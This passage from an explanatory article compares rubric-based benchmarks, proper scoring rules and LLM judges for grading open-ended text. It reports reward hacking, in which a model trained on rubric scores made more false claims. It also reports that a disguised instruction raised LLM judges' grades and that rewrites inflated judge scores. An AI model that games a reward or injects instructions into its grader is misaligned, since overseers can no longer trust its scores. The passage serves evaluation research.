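Many newer benchmarks replace the overall grade with a list of yes-or-no criteria. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, a language model marks each criterion true or false. Positive criteria describe what a good response does, while negative criteria describe defects that lose points only if the response shows them. Adding up points avoids the gambling that a pass mark on the total would encourage, but each criterion still has its own cutoff.

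A hypothetical criterion awards 5 points for stating that a claim must be filed within three years. In the second column, no criterion covers a wrong deadline, and in the third, a negative criterion deducts 5 points for one.

| What the response does | No criterion for the error | 5-point deduction for the error |
|---|---|---|
| States the right deadline | 5 | 5 |
| States the right deadline with a hedge | 5 or 0, depending on the judge | 5 or 0, depending on the judge |
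| Omits the deadline | 0 | 0 |
| States a wrong deadline | 0 | −5 |
| States a wrong deadline with a hedge | 0 | −5 or 0, depending on the judge |

Without the deduction, a false claim scores the same as an omitted one, so the model should always guess. With the deduction, the model should state a deadline only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, the same threshold as on AA-Omniscience. But the deduction applies only if the benchmark's developers foresaw the error and wrote a criterion for it. A lenient judge can also fail to penalize a hedged error, as in Gao and colleagues' training experiment.

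Rubrics can give little weight to criteria that guard against errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria from a collection used for training. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to verify a claim, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

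The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubric scores for medical and science questions. For the medical run with the more reliable judge, three frontier models compared the trained model's responses with the original's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's responses were longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

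This matches the prediction in the table above for the case where false claims lose no points, but the evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with more weight on errors, and they ran each setting only once. The comparison also relies on language models to judge factual correctness.

Some rubric designers deliberately remove credit for expressing doubt. *Rubricon* (2026), a tool that writes and refines rubrics, flags criteria that reward saying "I don't know" over making reasonable assumptions. One of its examples replaces "Labels any assumed values as assumptions" with a criterion for stating the value and using it consistently. The aim of stopping evasive responses from passing is reasonable, but a response that presents the assumption as fact now scores as well as one that labels it. Readers could have used the label to see which number to check.

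*Rubricon* also flags negative criteria because an empty response satisfies all of them. It makes an exception where only a negative criterion can sensibly test correctness. The objection is weak for a rubric like LexRubric's, where an empty response neither loses nor earns points. An evaluator can also discourage both empty and false responses. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) scores long answers by how many required points they cover, and its main coverage figure also depends on whether the answer is grounded.

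### Reading a text as a set of beliefs

Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, took the second approach and built a proper score for text. They worked with university courses in which students review each other's homework. The instructor also reviews some of the same submissions, and that review serves as the truth. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of one assignment and lists the points they make, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
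2. It marks each instructor review as agreeing or disagreeing with each point. The share that agree is the base rate for that point.
3. It marks the student's review in the same way, with "no view" as a third option.
4. A proper score compares the student's marks with the instructor's.

Because the points come from the instructor's reviews, a student can't raise the score by choosing only easy claims. If a student says nothing about a point, the method treats the student as believing the base rate.

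The score is V-shaped, like the honest-report curve of the zero-one score, but the tip of the V lies at the base rate instead of at one half. "No view" always earns 0.5. Correct claims earn more when they go against the usual outcome, and mistaken claims lose more when they go along with it. For a base rate p of at most one half, the scores are

1 for a correct "yes" and 0 for a mistaken "no",

½ + p/(2(1 − p)) for a correct "no" and ½ − p/(2(1 − p)) for a mistaken "yes".

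Above one half, "yes" and "no" swap roles. Here are the scores for a hypothetical assignment in which students write a proof by induction:

| Point | Base rate | "Yes", correct | "Yes", mistaken | "No", correct | "No", mistaken | No view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis is right | 80% | 0.625 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| The base case is right | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The induction step is sound | 20% | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 |

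Suppose a reviewer correctly finds that the hypothesis is right and the base case is wrong, but can't follow the induction step and says so. The reviewer scores 0.625, 1 and 0.5, which average 0.71. Guessing that the step is sound would earn an expected 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and guessing that it is unsound would earn 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. Both guesses match the 0.5 for honestly answering "no view", so the score is proper but not strictly proper. A reviewer who praises all three parts without reading them also has an expected average of 0.5.

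This result assumes that a reviewer either knows the truth about a point or knows only the base rate. Wu and Hartline consider this realistic for their data, because students backed their comments with evidence from the homework. If reviewers have partial knowledge, the three-way score can reward them for asserting something they think is probably false. Suppose a reviewer thinks the induction step has a 30% chance of being sound. Writing "the step is sound" earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.375 = 0.56 on average, while writing that it is probably unsound, which the model would mark as "no", earns 0.7 × 0.625 = 0.44. Calling the step sound scores best because 30% is above the base rate of 20%.

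A Brier score for each point would remove this incentive, but the language model would then have to turn "probably unsound" into a probability.

### When the language model misreads

Wu and Hartline prove that the method is proper if the language model reads every text correctly and writers either know a point or know only its base rate. They also prove that a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect to score higher than "I don't know" would, even if the model makes mistakes or the student tricks it. This is because the model turns whatever the student writes into some fixed set of marks, and a proper score gives no fixed set of marks a higher average than the base rates. The second result doesn't cover a student who has read the homework and knows which phrases the model misreads.

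According to *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), honesty remains optimal under a weaker condition, that the model misreads a view on any point less than half the time. Even then, a writer has a reason to choose wording that the model reads reliably. If the model often fails to detect a qualified judgment but always detects a blunt one, the blunt version will score better on average when the writer is right.

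Wu and Hartline tested the method on three courses by ranking the students on their average scores. The most consistent of the method's four versions scores only the two topics with the most points. The table compares this version with asking GPT-4 to grade each review. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings.

| | Algorithms 1 | Algorithms 2 | Mechanism design |
|---|---|---|---|
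| With the instructor's scores: Elicitation GPT | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| With the instructor's scores: GPT-4 asked directly | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| With overall course grades: Elicitation GPT | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| With overall course grades: GPT-4 asked directly | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The courses had only 23, 24 and 12 students in the data, so most of these differences are uncertain. The direct grades were also easy to manipulate. Adding a disguised instruction to score slightly higher raised them by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

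The results depended heavily on which language model read the text. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, the method's correlations with the instructor's scores in the two algorithms courses fell from 0.65 to 0.18 and 0.11. Wu and Hartline attribute the drop to poor summaries, which led the method to score the wrong topics. Newer models read better, but Mahmoud and colleagues found mistakes that directly affect how expressions of doubt are scored. In about a sixth of the cases where a training judge gave credit that all three reference models rejected, the response made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier.

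### Fitting a proper score to human ratings

A proper score can still weight points differently than people would. For example, an average over all points gives a flaw in the proof the same weight as a remark about layout, though an instructor may care only about the flaw. Lu and colleagues therefore use the instructor's ratings to determine the score for each point.

Each point has six adjustable numbers, one for each combination of three possible marks ("yes", "no" and "no view") and two possible truths. An optimizer chooses them to minimize the squared difference between the total and the instructor's rating, subject to constraints that keep the score proper. A writer who knows the truth must do at least as well by stating it as by any other report, and one who knows only the base rate must do at least as well with "no view" as with a guess.

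The data were 516 reviews from the two algorithms courses. The instructor rated each review from 0 to 10, and Gemini 2.5 models read the reviews.

| Score | Squared error | Correlation with the instructor's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted proper score | 1.73 | 0.72 |
| Same rating for every review | 3.74 | none |
| Elicitation GPT, average over all points | 9.54 | 0.29 |

The unfitted score's squared error is large partly because the score is on a different scale, so the correlations are the fairer comparison. On one assignment, the fitted score gave substantial weight to whether the algorithm's logic was correct and almost none to whether the submission was well structured, which suggests that the fitting produced sensible weights.

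The fit may look better than it would on new reviews, because the points differ between assignments, each point adds six parameters, and each assignment had only about 23 reviews. The main text describes no separate test set. A convincing test would fit the score on some reviews of an assignment and predict the ratings of the rest.

### Tests with rewritten texts

Agreement with human ratings doesn't show how a metric behaves once writers try to raise their scores. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* by rewriting peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions from seven datasets.

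One set of rewrites removed or corrupted information. For example, the team deleted every other sentence, cut a text to about a tenth of its length, reversed its verdict, or replaced it with one written from an abstract alone. A good metric's score should fall each time. The other set added no information: the team rephrased texts, appended empty filler, made the opinions more positive or negative, hedged every claim, or strengthened every claim as far as possible. A metric failed on these rewrites if its average score rose significantly.

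| Metric | Correlation with human ratings, four datasets | Failures when information was removed, of 37 | Failures when none was added, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| New statement-level metric | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

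Language-model judges agreed most closely with people but were also the easiest to manipulate. On a set of medical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored answers written from superficial information 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals. Older metrics that count shared words or compare text similarity, such as BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, each correlated negatively with human ratings on at least one dataset.

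The last three metrics in the table estimate how much information a text shares with its reference. GEM measures how much more probable the reference becomes to a language model that has read the candidate text. TVD-MI has a model decide whether two whole texts describe the same item. The new metric splits the reference into single statements, and a model marks which of them the candidate supports. It then does the same with references from other tasks and subtracts:

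score = share of its own reference supported − share of unrelated references supported.

A review that supports seven of ten statements in its own reference and two of ten in unrelated references scores 0.5 (0.7 − 0.2). Generic praise tends to raise both shares, so it adds little to the score.

In theory, rewriting a text without learning anything new can't increase the information it shares with the reference, but these metrics only estimate that information. If the estimate can be wrong by ε, a rewrite could still raise the average score by up to 2ε. A metric that hardly responds to anything can also easily pass the second set of tests, which may explain TVD-MI's mixed record. The new metric's perfect record on that set is more impressive because it failed only three tests in the first. It uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to read the texts, and the same model failed 20 of the 30 tests when used as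 a judge, so the improvement came from the metric's design. A model trained against the metric might still find tricks that these fixed rewrites didn't cover.

Xu and colleagues describe their metrics as distinct from proper scoring rules, and the difference affects whether the metrics reward honesty. A false claim about a point in the reference scores the same as leaving the point out. If the unrelated references come from similar tasks, an uninformed guess doesn't raise the score on average, because it is as likely to match them as its own reference. But a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is above the base rate. The reviewer who thinks the induction step has a 30% chance of being sound would again score better by calling it sound.

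### Hedging words and human raters

Lu and colleagues give "likely correct" as an example of a 70% belief, but then leave out degrees of doubt because the reviews in their data didn't express them. An evaluator could score such phrases by publishing a table in which "probably" means 70% and "almost certainly" means 95%. Under the Brier score, a writer who is 85% sure would then choose "almost certainly", because 95% is closer to 85% than 70% is. That choice would be honest to readers who knew the table but might mislead others. Yona and colleagues propose matching the wording to how consistently a model repeats its answer, but this doesn't supply a probability that the answer is right. Asking for a probability beside each important claim avoids having to translate words into numbers.

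Human raters may also prefer confident prose, in which case a metric that agrees with them would reward it too. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tells its language-model judge not to reward confident wording by itself. Xu and colleagues tested four language-model judges on five datasets. Hedging every claim significantly raised the average score in all 20 tests, and strengthening every claim raised it in 19. Plain rephrasing did so in 22 of 28, so the judges may have been responding mainly to the polish that a language model adds when it rewrites a text, rather than to confidence.

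The experiment can't show whether people share this weakness, because the human ratings covered only the original texts. If people do prefer confidence, fitting the score to their ratings could reduce the reward for "no view" until it only ties with a guess, but Lu and colleagues' constraints prevent the guess from scoring better on average for a writer who knows only the base rate.
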